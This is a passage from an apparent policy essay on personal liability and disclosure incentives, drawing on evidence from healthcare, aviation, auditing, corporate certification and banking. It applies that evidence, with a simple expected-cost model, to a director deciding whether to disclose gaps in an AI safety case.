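*Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, found similar fears in interviews with 15 laboratory workers and five people from aviation. Twelve of the 15 laboratory workers said that staff at their organisations reported only serious incidents, for reasons that included blame, stigma, paperwork and the extra rules that tended to follow a report. In one laboratory, a vial burst and splashed the eyes of a worker who was handling HIV samples.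 The worker feared a scolding more than an untreated infection, and a colleague had to persuade them to tell anyone. Vijayan recruited the interviewees from her own network, so they may not be typical.

### What clinicians say stops them

Larger surveys agree that many clinicians fear blame, but often find that another barrier to reporting matters more. In the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's 2018 hospital survey, on average only 47% of staff answered positively about whether their hospital avoided holding mistakes against them. Sue Evans and colleagues (2006) asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia what stopped them from reporting incidents. The most common answer, chosen by about 60%, was that they never heard what happened afterwards. Over half of the doctors also said that the form took too long or that the incident had seemed trivial.

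People may not admit to being afraid, even in an anonymous survey. A study by the inspector general of the US health department (2012) relied less on what staff said about themselves. Reviewers searched Medicare patients' records for signs of harm, then checked whether hospital staff had reported it. Staff had reported only about 14% of the harmful events. Hospital administrators said that staff had not recognised about 62% of the events as something to report. The remaining 25% or so were events that staff usually reported but had not this time. The administrators had an interest in blaming misunderstanding rather than fear, but if they were even roughly right, immunity alone would have left most of the harm unreported.

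Thomas Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in the United States, where patients often sue doctors, and Canada, where lawsuits are much less common. Doctors in the two countries had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, and those who thought a lawsuit likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Nearly all the doctors favoured disclosing serious errors.

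Their support for disclosure weakened when, in a companion paper, Gallagher's team described serious errors and asked the doctors what they would tell the patient. Only 42% would say outright that there had been an error, while 56% would mention the harm but not the error. Explicit disclosure was more common when the patient would probably notice the error (51%) than when it was less obvious (32%). These conversations were hypothetical, and doctors may be less candid in real ones. The results match what Houtman heard from pilots and controllers, that people disclose more readily when someone else could find out.

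### After two criminal convictions

In 2015, an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had been covering for absent colleagues on a day when the hospital's computer system failed. The High Court removed her from the medical register in January 2018, and the Court of Appeal restored her that August. Many doctors believed prosecutors had used reflections on her mistakes that she had written for her training. An organisation that had represented her said the jury never saw these notes. Doctors may still have become more guarded in what they wrote, because they believed it could be used against them.

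Later in 2018, the British Medical Association surveyed nearly 8,000 doctors. More than half worried that they would be unfairly blamed for errors caused by pressure or failures in the system, and about half said they were practising more defensively. Without comparable answers from before the case, the survey can't show what the case changed. The total number of incident reports in the English health service is also a poor test. It was about two million a year and kept rising in those years, but nurses and other staff file most of the reports, so the total would have changed little even if doctors had almost stopped reporting.

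In 2022, a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had given a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. She had told colleagues about the mistake immediately, and prosecutors used her statements to investigators. The hospital, which had not properly reported the death to the authorities, was not charged. A judge gave Vaught three years' probation. The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage reporting.

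This was a reasonable prediction, because anyone following the case could see that the person who was honest ended up in court. But hospitals do not usually publish incident counts, and research since the verdict seems to consist mostly of asking nurses how they feel or what they would do. Their answers may not match their behaviour, since some who say they would stay silent may speak up when a patient's life depends on it, and some who promise honesty may lose their nerve. In 2024, Kentucky protected health workers from prosecution for most errors. Comparing reporting in its hospitals with reporting in neighbouring states might eventually be more informative.

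### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Doctors who hide a mistake to avoid a lawsuit may also be overestimating the risk of disclosure, since admitting the mistake may make patients less likely to sue. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating harm to patients, telling them about errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. The monthly rate of new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits. Lawsuits fell 65%, and the hospitals spent much less on compensation and lawyers.

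Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during the later years, so the programme cannot explain all of the improvement. It was also easier to run there than in most places, because the university employed its doctors, owned the insurer and often accepted legal responsibility itself. When a doctor admitted an error, any compensation came mainly from her employer. This is close to the proposal that companies should pay for harm so that individuals can speak freely, and Michigan is modest evidence that such an arrangement can last.

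Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017) followed similar programmes in two Massachusetts hospital systems. Of the 989 events they examined, 91% did not qualify for compensation, usually because the care had been adequate or the harm minor. The median payment for the rest was $75,000, and only 5% of all the events led to a claim or lawsuit. Kachalia, Mello and colleagues (2018) later compared these hospitals with others that had no such programme. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the hospitals with programmes and did not get worse at any. The comparison makes this better evidence than Michigan's, but the benefit is smaller.

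Most of these studies measured the consequences of disclosure rather than whether doctors became more honest. Bruce Lambert and colleagues (2016) found that incident reports nearly doubled and claims halved after a hospital system at the University of Illinois introduced a programme that included open disclosure. The programme also changed how the hospital investigated incidents and supported its staff, so, as in Denmark, the effects of the different changes are hard to separate.

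Another approach is to change the law of evidence. Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology against her in court. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) tested whether these laws reduced malpractice risk, using data from an insurer that covered about 90% of the doctors in one specialty. They found no substantial effect for doctors who regularly performed surgery. Doctors who did not regularly perform surgery were more likely to be sued in states with apology laws, and claims against them cost more to settle. An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu (2011) had found that the laws sped up settlements and reduced payments for severe injuries.

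McMichael's team suggest that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she would not otherwise have noticed. The law keeps the apology out of court, but her lawyer can look for other evidence. Most of the laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", and not admissions such as "I gave you the wrong dose". NASA's system avoids the problem because it protects the pilot from the penalty, wherever the evidence comes from. A law that only kept the director's entry about the unexplained files out of court would have the same weakness as an apology law, because victims could still learn from the entry which test logs to ask for.

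### From incident reports to safety cases

The evidence applies best to the director's engineers. Like controllers and nurses, they see something odd, may fear blame, and have to decide whether to tell anyone. The evidence from Denmark and Illinois suggests that they will report more if the company protects them, makes reporting easy and tells them what it did with the information. They also need to know what to look for, because an engineer who thinks a stray file is trivial won't mention it even if he feels safe.

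The director's decision differs from those of pilots and doctors in ways that make protection less likely to work. A near miss is usually recorded on radar or remembered by somebody, but a gap in understanding may leave no trace, especially if the only sign of it was a remark in a corridor. If pilots and doctors disclose less when nobody else could find out, she probably will too. Admitting a serious gap may also prevent the release, so she would still have a reason not to disclose it even if she no longer feared prison.

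The aviation schemes also don't cover the case the director worries about most, because both the Danish immunity and the American waiver exclude accidents. They encourage people to report near misses, where no one has died and prosecutors have little reason to act. The director needs to know what will happen if she lists a gap, signs the safety case, and the model then kills someone. None of these studies tests a promise of protection that would still hold after a disaster, and she might doubt that politicians would keep one.

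Confidentiality is just as hard to copy. At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. But the person approving the model has to read the director's safety case, and many people want companies to publish such documents. If publicity alone halved Danish reporting in 1998, publishing every safety case in full could make signatories less candid even where they face no penalty. One compromise would be to publish a summary and give the regulator the complete list of gaps.

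The engineers Woodlock questioned come closest to the position of a safety-case signatory, since they too sign a judgement that something is safe. But he asked them about incident reports, not about doubts they might have recorded when releasing an aircraft, and nobody seems to have compared what such engineers write under different liability rules.

Aviation can also tolerate some underreporting. If controllers report only half of their near misses, investigators will probably still learn about a confusing panel, because several people will have had trouble with it. But the director signs only one document, and if she leaves out the unexplained files, the person approving the release may never hear of them.

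## Do personal signatures make disclosure more candid? Evidence from company accounts, audit and banking

Executives who certify accounts, auditors who approve them and bankers who answer for a department are closer to the director's position than pilots or nurses are, because they are supposed to disclose weaknesses in something they vouch for. Company accounts also give researchers an unusual chance to check this disclosure, because a company that finds a serious error in its past accounts has to publish a correction, known as a restatement. Anyone can then see whether the people who signed the original accounts had given a warning.

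### What American executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose bosses said they had not known of the fraud. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. The U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* requires each to state that she has reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. She also states that the accounts fairly present the company's finances.

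The rest of the certificate mainly concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. The two officers accept responsibility for these controls and state that they have recently evaluated them and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant deficiencies. An executive who has never asked about the controls can't honestly sign, so she gains less by avoiding bad news.

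Section 906 adds criminal penalties. It requires the same two officers to certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. According to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to 20. The maximum fines are $1 million and $5 million respectively.

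Prosecutors still have to prove what the officer knew. In 2005, Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, became the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

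Under section 404, managers also publish a yearly assessment of the controls, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error, the company has a "material weakness", and its managers are not allowed to call the controls effective. A material weakness is much like an assurance deficit in a safety case, because the accounts may be correct but the company might not notice if they weren't.

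### Weaknesses that companies admitted too late

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and were shown to have had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over the years.

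Since every company in the sample had a weakness, those that reported none had either missed it or hidden it. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, were large, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of control problems, or had auditors who put in more effort. A need for money gives managers a reason to hide a weakness they know about, and extra effort helps auditors find one, so some of the unreported weaknesses were probably hidden and others missed.

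These are poor results for a law backed by prison sentences, and they suggest that a signature alone may not produce candour. But they don't show that signatures made executives less candid. Before the Act, most American companies did not have to publish such weaknesses, so even 32.4% may have been an improvement. The sample also leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate. Rice and Weber warn that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls did not lead to a restatement.

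The decline over time is harder to interpret. Weber recalls in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* that the early years came soon after the public had seen executives in handcuffs. Perhaps executives disclosed more while they were afraid and less once they saw that prosecutions were rare. But regulators also made the auditing standard for internal controls less demanding in 2007, so auditors may have found fewer weaknesses.

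### What happened to the companies that gave a warning

In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) examined whether companies were penalised for failing to report material weaknesses in their internal controls. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. They compared how often each group faced penalties, allowing for the size and duration of the error and the stock market's reaction to the restatement.

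The companies that had given a warning generally fared worse. The American Accounting Association gives these differences:

| After the restatement | How much more likely if the company had reported a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
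| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

The largest difference was in whether the two people who sign the certificates kept their jobs. Rice and colleagues think that reporting a weakness makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know about the conditions that led to the error. They describe the evidence on action by the Commission as weaker than the rest. They found no sign that silence about weak controls brought extra penalties, even among companies that had probably misstated their accounts on purpose.

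These results clearly illustrate the case for protecting people who disclose. If our director lists the unexplained files and the model later causes harm, her entry could be used in the same way as an early report of weak controls. The results are also a problem for the proposal to punish only concealment, because American law already forbids misleading statements about controls, but in practice companies did not seem to be penalised for them. Rice and colleagues call for strict enforcement but concede that it would be difficult, because judging whether controls are effective involves so much discretion.

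Other explanations are possible. The companies that reported weaknesses may have had worse ones, in ways the researchers could not measure, and their boards may have had good reason to replace the management. Of the 525 companies that gave no warning, 314 admitted to control weaknesses when they restated their accounts. Some of the other 211 may have had decent controls and made an honest mistake, in which case more lenient treatment would be fair.

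The comparison also covers only companies that restated, and disclosure may prevent some restatements. Suppose 100 companies report a weakness and 100 similar ones keep quiet. Investors respond to the warnings by demanding repairs, so only 20 of the first group later restate, against 40 of the second. If shareholders sue 50% of those 20 companies and 40% of those 40, they bring 10 lawsuits against the first group and 16 against the second. A study of restatements would then link disclosure to a higher rate of lawsuits, although companies that disclosed were less likely to be sued overall. Whether the real figures look like this is unknown.

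### Audit partners who sign their own names

An auditor resembles the director more than a chief executive does, because the auditor approves a document that other people wrote. An auditor who is satisfied gives a clean opinion. One who disagrees with something in the accounts, or could not check it, can give a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are fair except on that point. A qualified opinion is therefore a kind of listed gap, and clients dislike receiving one.

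In Britain, audit partners used to sign only their firm's name. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, the partner in charge has had to sign personally. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared the first year under this rule with the year before. They found significantly more qualified opinions and higher audit fees. Companies were also less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target and made fewer unusual accruals (accounting entries that change profit without cash changing hands). Narrowly met targets and unusual accruals can both be signs of manipulation.

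Qualified opinions became more common after British auditors had to sign in their own names. If personal signatures made auditors hide their doubts, these opinions should have become rarer. The rule took effect during a financial crisis, which could have caused the increase by itself. But Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries, which went through the same crisis, and the results generally still pointed to better audits.

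The higher fees could mean that partners worked harder or that they were protecting themselves. Posner's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* reprints a passage in which Carcello and Li discuss earlier experiments. In one, accountable auditors did better because they looked at a wider range of evidence, not because they did more of the same tests. In another, accountability helped only auditors who had both good knowledge and strong problem-solving skills. The second result is discouraging for AI, where even the best-informed signatory may not know enough for accountability to help.

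The Netherlands introduced a similar signature rule, but Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, they compared Dutch audits from before and after the change, and compared Dutch audits with British ones from a time when British partners did not yet sign.

### Naming partners in the United States

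In 2009 the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, considered requiring personal signatures from audit partners. It argued that signing itself has a psychological effect. Audit firms objected that partners would face more lawsuits and would order unnecessary checks to protect themselves. Under the compromise adopted in PCAOB (2015), partners still sign in the firm's name, but the firm identifies the partner on a separate form, due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing.

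In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019) compared the same companies' audits before and after the American rule took effect in January 2017. Several measures changed, mostly in the direction of better audits. To check whether the rule had caused these changes, they looked for the same changes in audits it should not have affected. One comparison group was companies that already named their audit partner at shareholder meetings and published this online. Another was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule began.

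Most of the apparent effect disappeared. The newly named partners did not differ significantly from the comparison groups on eight of nine measures of quality. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other group. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the largest plausible effect on unusual accruals in this study was much smaller than the effect Carcello and Li had found in Britain.

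The exception was how quickly companies recognised bad news in their profits compared with good news. This is probably the measure closest to candour, and it improved against both comparison groups. The result deserves little weight, though, because nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time, and accountants disagree about whether this measure works.

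*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reports a more favourable result, with higher audit quality and higher fees in the first year. But it mainly compares the year before the rule with the year after, and the other study found that method misleading once it added a comparison group. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* links the rule to auditors detecting more weaknesses in internal controls. It also cites an experiment in which auditors made more aggressive judgements when the partner was identified. Overall, the American evidence suggests that naming partners had little effect, good or bad, in the first year.

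The British rule may have had more effect because a British partner signs the opinion itself, whereas an American partner's name appears on a form that few investors read. American partners also already faced PCAOB inspections and class actions, which British law did not allow, so being named may have added little to their worries. Audit firms objected much less once the name moved to a separate form, which suggests that they expected it to add little liability. The Dutch result is hard to explain by where the name appears, though, because Dutch partners did sign the opinion.

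There is little reason to rely on the act of signing alone to make people more honest. The best-known experiments on this, published in 2012, appeared to show that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. Later experiments failed to reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found that some of the data appeared to be fabricated.

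Naming one person may also make colleagues less careful. A theoretical paper also called *What's in a Name?* points out that partners in an audit firm normally check one another's work because they share a reputation. If only the named partner's reputation suffers, the others have less reason to check. In an AI company, the head of research might likewise check a safety case less closely once the director's name is on it.

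### Separating the signature from the money

Some of these rules changed who was named without changing how much that person could lose. Britain did the opposite in 2001, when it allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships. Suppose a firm has $50 million and loses a $150 million lawsuit. In a traditional partnership, all the partners might have to pay towards the remaining $100 million from their own savings. In a limited liability partnership, only the negligent partner's savings are at risk.

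*The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) compared audit firms that switched to limited liability with firms that did not. The switch had no significant effect on how often auditors issued modified opinions (which include qualified opinions) or on the paper's other measures of audit quality. The protection did, however, lead firms to take on riskier clients.

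After the switch, the partner who conducts a negligent audit is still liable and only his colleagues gain protection, so this result does not show that personal liability has no effect on candour. Lennox and Li contrast their result with a study of Chinese audits by Michael Firth and colleagues, which compared traditional partnerships with audit companies in which even the negligent partner's savings were protected. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions.

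Removing the colleagues' liability made no measurable difference in Britain, while auditors in China seemed more willing to publish their doubts when their own money was at risk. This supports holding the signatory liable and suggests that extending liability to her colleagues would add little. But this is only one comparison. Lennox and Li point out that other safeguards were weaker in China, and the two kinds of firm may have differed in other ways.

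Auditors can also be candid more easily than the director, who exposes a problem in her own company's product when she lists a gap, and may have helped to build that product. An auditor who qualifies an opinion is mainly exposing a problem in somebody else's accounts, and he protects himself if the accounts turn out to be wrong. An outside reviewer who signed the safety case would be in a position more like the auditor's.

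### British bankers with written responsibilities

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banking in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If her firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalise her by showing that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. She must also tell regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know.

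For its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) interviewed 45 people at 15 banks and building societies, along with several industry bodies, about three years after the regime began. Some firms described a "culture of fear" in the early days. They said it had since mostly gone because they had encouraged staff to challenge decisions and regulators had been cooperative. Every firm said it had worked on making it safe to speak up.

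The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, was also positive. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that 94% of the senior managers surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. It also found that their early nervousness had eased.

This is weak evidence about candour, because each regulator asked people it supervises whether its own rules worked. The FCA did not check the interviews against documents. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms the PRA surveyed were less than a tenth of those it regulated. Everyone Reid interviewed for the article asked to remain anonymous, even though the regime is supposed to have made people more open.

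Firms must tell regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received only 16 such notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, although about 7,850 people held approved positions. If the number of people in those positions was roughly constant, firms sent about one notification a year for every 2,200 senior managers. Either the managers behaved extremely well or firms were reluctant to report them. If hardly anyone faced consequences, that could also explain why the fear went away.

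A few individuals have paid penalties, including one for a lack of candour. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter to the FCA that played down his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Emails that the regulator obtained from another bank contradicted the letter. The FCA banned him from senior positions in finance, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and a fine of about £1.1 million. A signatory can therefore be liable for a misleading document that other people drafted, but the regulator needed emails from outside the company to prove it was misleading.

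In July 2025, the Treasury and the two regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping senior managers personally accountable. Fewer senior appointments would need approval in advance, and the Treasury wanted to take the certification rules for less senior staff out of legislation so that regulators could replace them with something simpler. The proposals responded to complaints about cost and delay. Those complaints give some indication of what firms minded most, but firms would be unlikely to complain that the rules had made them less honest, even if they had.

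### When accountability makes people self-critical

Psychologists have tested more directly how people think when they expect to answer for a judgement. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to move towards that view. People who had already committed to a position mostly looked for ways to defend it, which Lerner and Tetlock call "defensive bolstering".

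People were most likely to criticise their own reasoning if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would be accountable to an audience. It also helped if they did not know the audience's views and believed that the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about how they reached a judgement than about a particular result.

In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992), students put a company's money into one of its products and then learned that the product was doing badly. Students who expected to be judged on how well they made their next decision were less inclined to keep backing the product than students who expected to be judged on the result. People judged on results may feel that only the product's recovery can vindicate them.

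Most of these experiments involved students who risked some embarrassment, so we can't infer from them what someone who risks prison would do. But they fit a finding by Rice and Weber that companies were more likely to report a weakness if they had recently changed their managers or auditor. A finance chief who certified last year that the controls were effective would have to contradict herself to report an old weakness this year, but a successor would not. New managers may also want to blame their predecessors, or may have been hired because the company was already in trouble, but commitment to an earlier claim is plausibly part of the explanation.

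They might also help explain why signatures have had such mixed effects. An audit partner knows before the work starts that he will have to sign, and he has not yet told anyone that this year's accounts are correct. A chief executive, by contrast, is certifying controls he has run all year, to investors who want to hear that they work. The penalties that Rice and colleagues measured also followed a bad outcome, the restatement, and there was little sign that anyone gave credit for a good process.

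The British banking rules come closer to judging the process, because a senior manager who took reasonable steps is not liable even if things go wrong. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that left many of the bank's customers unable to use their accounts. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier doing the work. Even so, the PRA examined his process because the migration had gone wrong. Many senior managers also told the FCA they were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business.

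The director with the unexplained files could be in either position, and the amount she could lose may be the same in both. She has reason to look for gaps she might otherwise ignore if the company names her as signatory when training begins and an independent reviewer will ask how she investigated each anomaly. But if the company asks her to sign a week before a launch she has already promised the board, she has reason to decide the files are harmless.

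Once the model is on sale, the signatory will have publicly committed herself to the release. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that further accountability will mostly make her better at defending it. This is another reason to let engineers take new warnings to someone else, provided that person can withdraw the model.

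## When admitting a gap costs a signatory more than silence

Before the launch, the director can still choose what to find out and what to write down. A simple model with invented numbers shows how different rules might change her choice. If a court or regulator sanctions her, she loses 10 units, each worth roughly a year of her pay. The chance that her company's AI system causes serious harm is 2%, whatever she decides.

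- If she discloses a gap, the release slips, which costs her 0.3 units. If harm follows, her own words count against her and the chance of a sanction is 50%. Her expected cost is 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.40.
- If she hides it, the chance that somebody finds out is 20%. If they do and there has been harm, the chance of a sanction is 60%. Her expected cost is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.024.
- If she never looks, she can truthfully say that she did not know, and the chance of a sanction after harm is only 5%. Her expected cost is 0.02 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.01.

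On average, disclosing therefore costs her nearly five months' pay, hiding costs about nine days' pay, and not looking costs less than four days' pay. She already knows about the unexplained files, so she can only disclose or hide them. She has all three choices for anything an audit of the AI-written scoring code might find.

A legislature might respond by making the sanction harsher. If the director's personal loss doubles to 20 units, her expected loss is 0.50 units if she discloses the gap, 0.048 if she hides it and 0.02 if she doesn't look for it. Hiding now lowers her expected loss by 0.452 units compared with disclosing, up from 0.376. The ratio between the two losses has narrowed, but she cares about the difference. Hiding has become more attractive because, after harm, a director who disclosed the gap has a 50% chance of a sanction and one who hid it has only a 12% chance (60% of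 20%), so most of any extra punishment falls on the director who disclosed.

Immunity for disclosure would not be enough either, because it would remove the risk of a sanction but not the delay. A signatory who disclosed a gap would still lose 0.30, more than 12 times the loss from hiding it.

### Adding penalties and a safe harbour

Suppose the law adds a penalty of 2 units for concealment, which applies whenever someone discovers it, even if no harm has occurred. The expected loss from hiding a gap is then 0.024 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.424, slightly more than from disclosing it. If inspectors looked for concealment only after harm, the penalty would have to exceed 94 units to make hiding worse than disclosing.

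A safe harbour, like those for American carmakers and polluters, could also cut the discloser's chance of a sanction from 50% to 5%. Disclosing would then cost 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.31. Not looking would still cost only 0.01, and would remain the cheapest choice unless the law also penalised failure to investigate. With a penalty of 2 units and a 20% chance of detection, not looking would cost 0.01 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.41.

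| Rules | Disclose | Hide | Not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions after harm only | 0.40 | 0.024 | 0.01 |
| The same, with the personal loss doubled | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.02 |
| Concealment penalty | 0.40 | 0.424 | 0.01 |
| Concealment penalty and safe harbour | 0.31 | 0.424 | 0.01 |
| Both of these and a penalty for not investigating | 0.31 | 0.424 | 0.41 |
| Both penalties, no safe harbour, loss doubled | 0.50 | 0.448 | 0.42 |
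| Both penalties and safe harbour, loss doubled | 0.32 | 0.448 | 0.42 |

The safe harbour matters more when the personal loss is large. If the loss is 10 units, the two penalties alone are just enough to make disclosure the director's best option. If the loss is 20 units, with only the penalties in place, the director does best by not looking. Adding the safe harbour makes disclosure the best option again.

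In general, let D be the cost of delay, h the chance of harm and L her personal loss. The chance of a sanction after harm is a if she disclosed, b if somebody discovers that she hid the gap, and c if she never looked. Inspectors discover concealment with probability q and fine her F. They discover a failure to investigate with probability m and fine her G. Disclosure is the cheapest choice if both of these hold:

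- qF > D + hL(a − qb)
- mG > D + hL(a − c)

The signatory will disclose the gap only if the expected penalty for silence exceeds the cost of delay plus any extra risk of a sanction from admitting it. A harsher sanction pushes her towards hiding the gap if a is greater than qb, as it is without the safe harbour (50% against 12%). The safe harbour lowers a to 5%, so a harsher sanction then pushes her towards disclosure. Personal liability and protection for disclosure can therefore work well together, although their supporters often present them as alternatives.

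### A discount for owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyse a similar choice between disclosing and hiding, made by people who can report their own offences. In their model, an authority inspects people at random and fines those who have done something harmful. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller fine and avoids inspection. People confess only if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. A factory owner with a 20% chance of having to pay $100,000 will therefore confess if the fine for confessing is $20,000 or less.

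If the fine for confessing is exactly $20,000, confessing costs the factory as much as silence did on average, so the law deters pollution as well as before. The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect the factories that confess. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that real discounts were often too small to achieve this.

The director would need an impossibly large discount. Under the original rules, admitting the gap costs her 0.40 and silence costs 0.024. Most of the 0.40 comes from delay, which no court can waive, but her company could reduce that cost by paying her the same bonus whether or not the release slips. Suppose this cuts the cost of delay from 0.3 to 0.05. With the safe harbour, disclosing then costs only 0.06. A concealment penalty of about 0.2 would be enough to make hiding the gap more costly than disclosing it, instead of more than 1.4. For failing to investigate,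 a penalty of 0.25 would be just about enough, instead of 1.5. Changing how the company pays her could therefore make much of the increase in penalties unnecessary.

Kaplow and Shavell also point out that if the scheme gets every guilty person to confess, the only people the authority punishes for staying silent are innocent people, because of inspectors' mistakes. In practice, some guilty people will stay silent too. But a director who honestly thought the files were trivial could be among those punished, which is a reason not to make the concealment penalty enormous.

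### When it pays not to know

The concealment penalty also gives the director a strong reason not to run the audit. Under the original rules, she could run the audit, find something and hide it for 0.024 units, only 0.014 more than not looking. With the concealment penalty and the safe harbour, anything she finds costs her at least 0.31 units, which is 0.30 more than not looking and about 20 times the original difference.

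People can be tempted to stay ignorant strategically even when no law is involved. In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), students chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave another student with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters took the $5. In another version, they had to press a button to see how their choice would affect the other student. Pressing it was free, but 44% did not. A review of such experiments by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) found that about 40% of people avoided learning how their choices would affect others when they could.

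Organisations also overlook uncomfortable knowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that this "strategic overlooking" let serious safety problems persist while everyone followed the formal procedures.

Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) how a company's liability for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for them. Suppose employees commit 10 offences a year, the authorities discover 10% of them, and the company pays a $1 million fine for each one discovered, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. It then hires investigators, who deter half of the offences. But the investigators' files help the authorities discover 40% of the remaining five, so the company's expected fines double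 to $2 million.

The proposal to make the company pay for all harm, whatever anyone knew, assumes that it would always have to pay in full. If it paid only when someone could prove that its system caused the harm, an audit might supply that proof.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Reinier Kraakman favour reducing the penalty for companies that monitor their staff, report offences and cooperate. In the example above, a fine of $200,000 per offence for such a company would cut its expected bill to $400,000, so it would hire the investigators. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico consider factories that may avoid testing for pollution because regulators could use the results against them. A factory needs a reason to test and a reason to fix what it finds, and a rule that provides one can weaken the other.

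The safe harbour weakens the director's incentive to reduce the risk of harm after she discloses the gap. Suppose she could then cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1% by restricting how customers use the AI system. This would reduce her expected sanction by 0.05 units without the safe harbour, but by only 0.005 with it. This is another reason to make the safe harbour conditional on such a restriction.

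Courts can already treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. The engineer's remark about the AI system's caution might give the director such a belief, depending on how seriously she took it. She has no particular reason to think the scoring code is faulty, so declining the audit would probably not count as wilful blindness.

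A much stricter court alone would not change her choice. If she were certain to be sanctioned after harm for not having looked, her expected loss from not looking would be 0.02 × 10 = 0.20, still less than her loss from the delay. Harm is too rare in this example for a penalty that depends on it to outweigh a certain delay.

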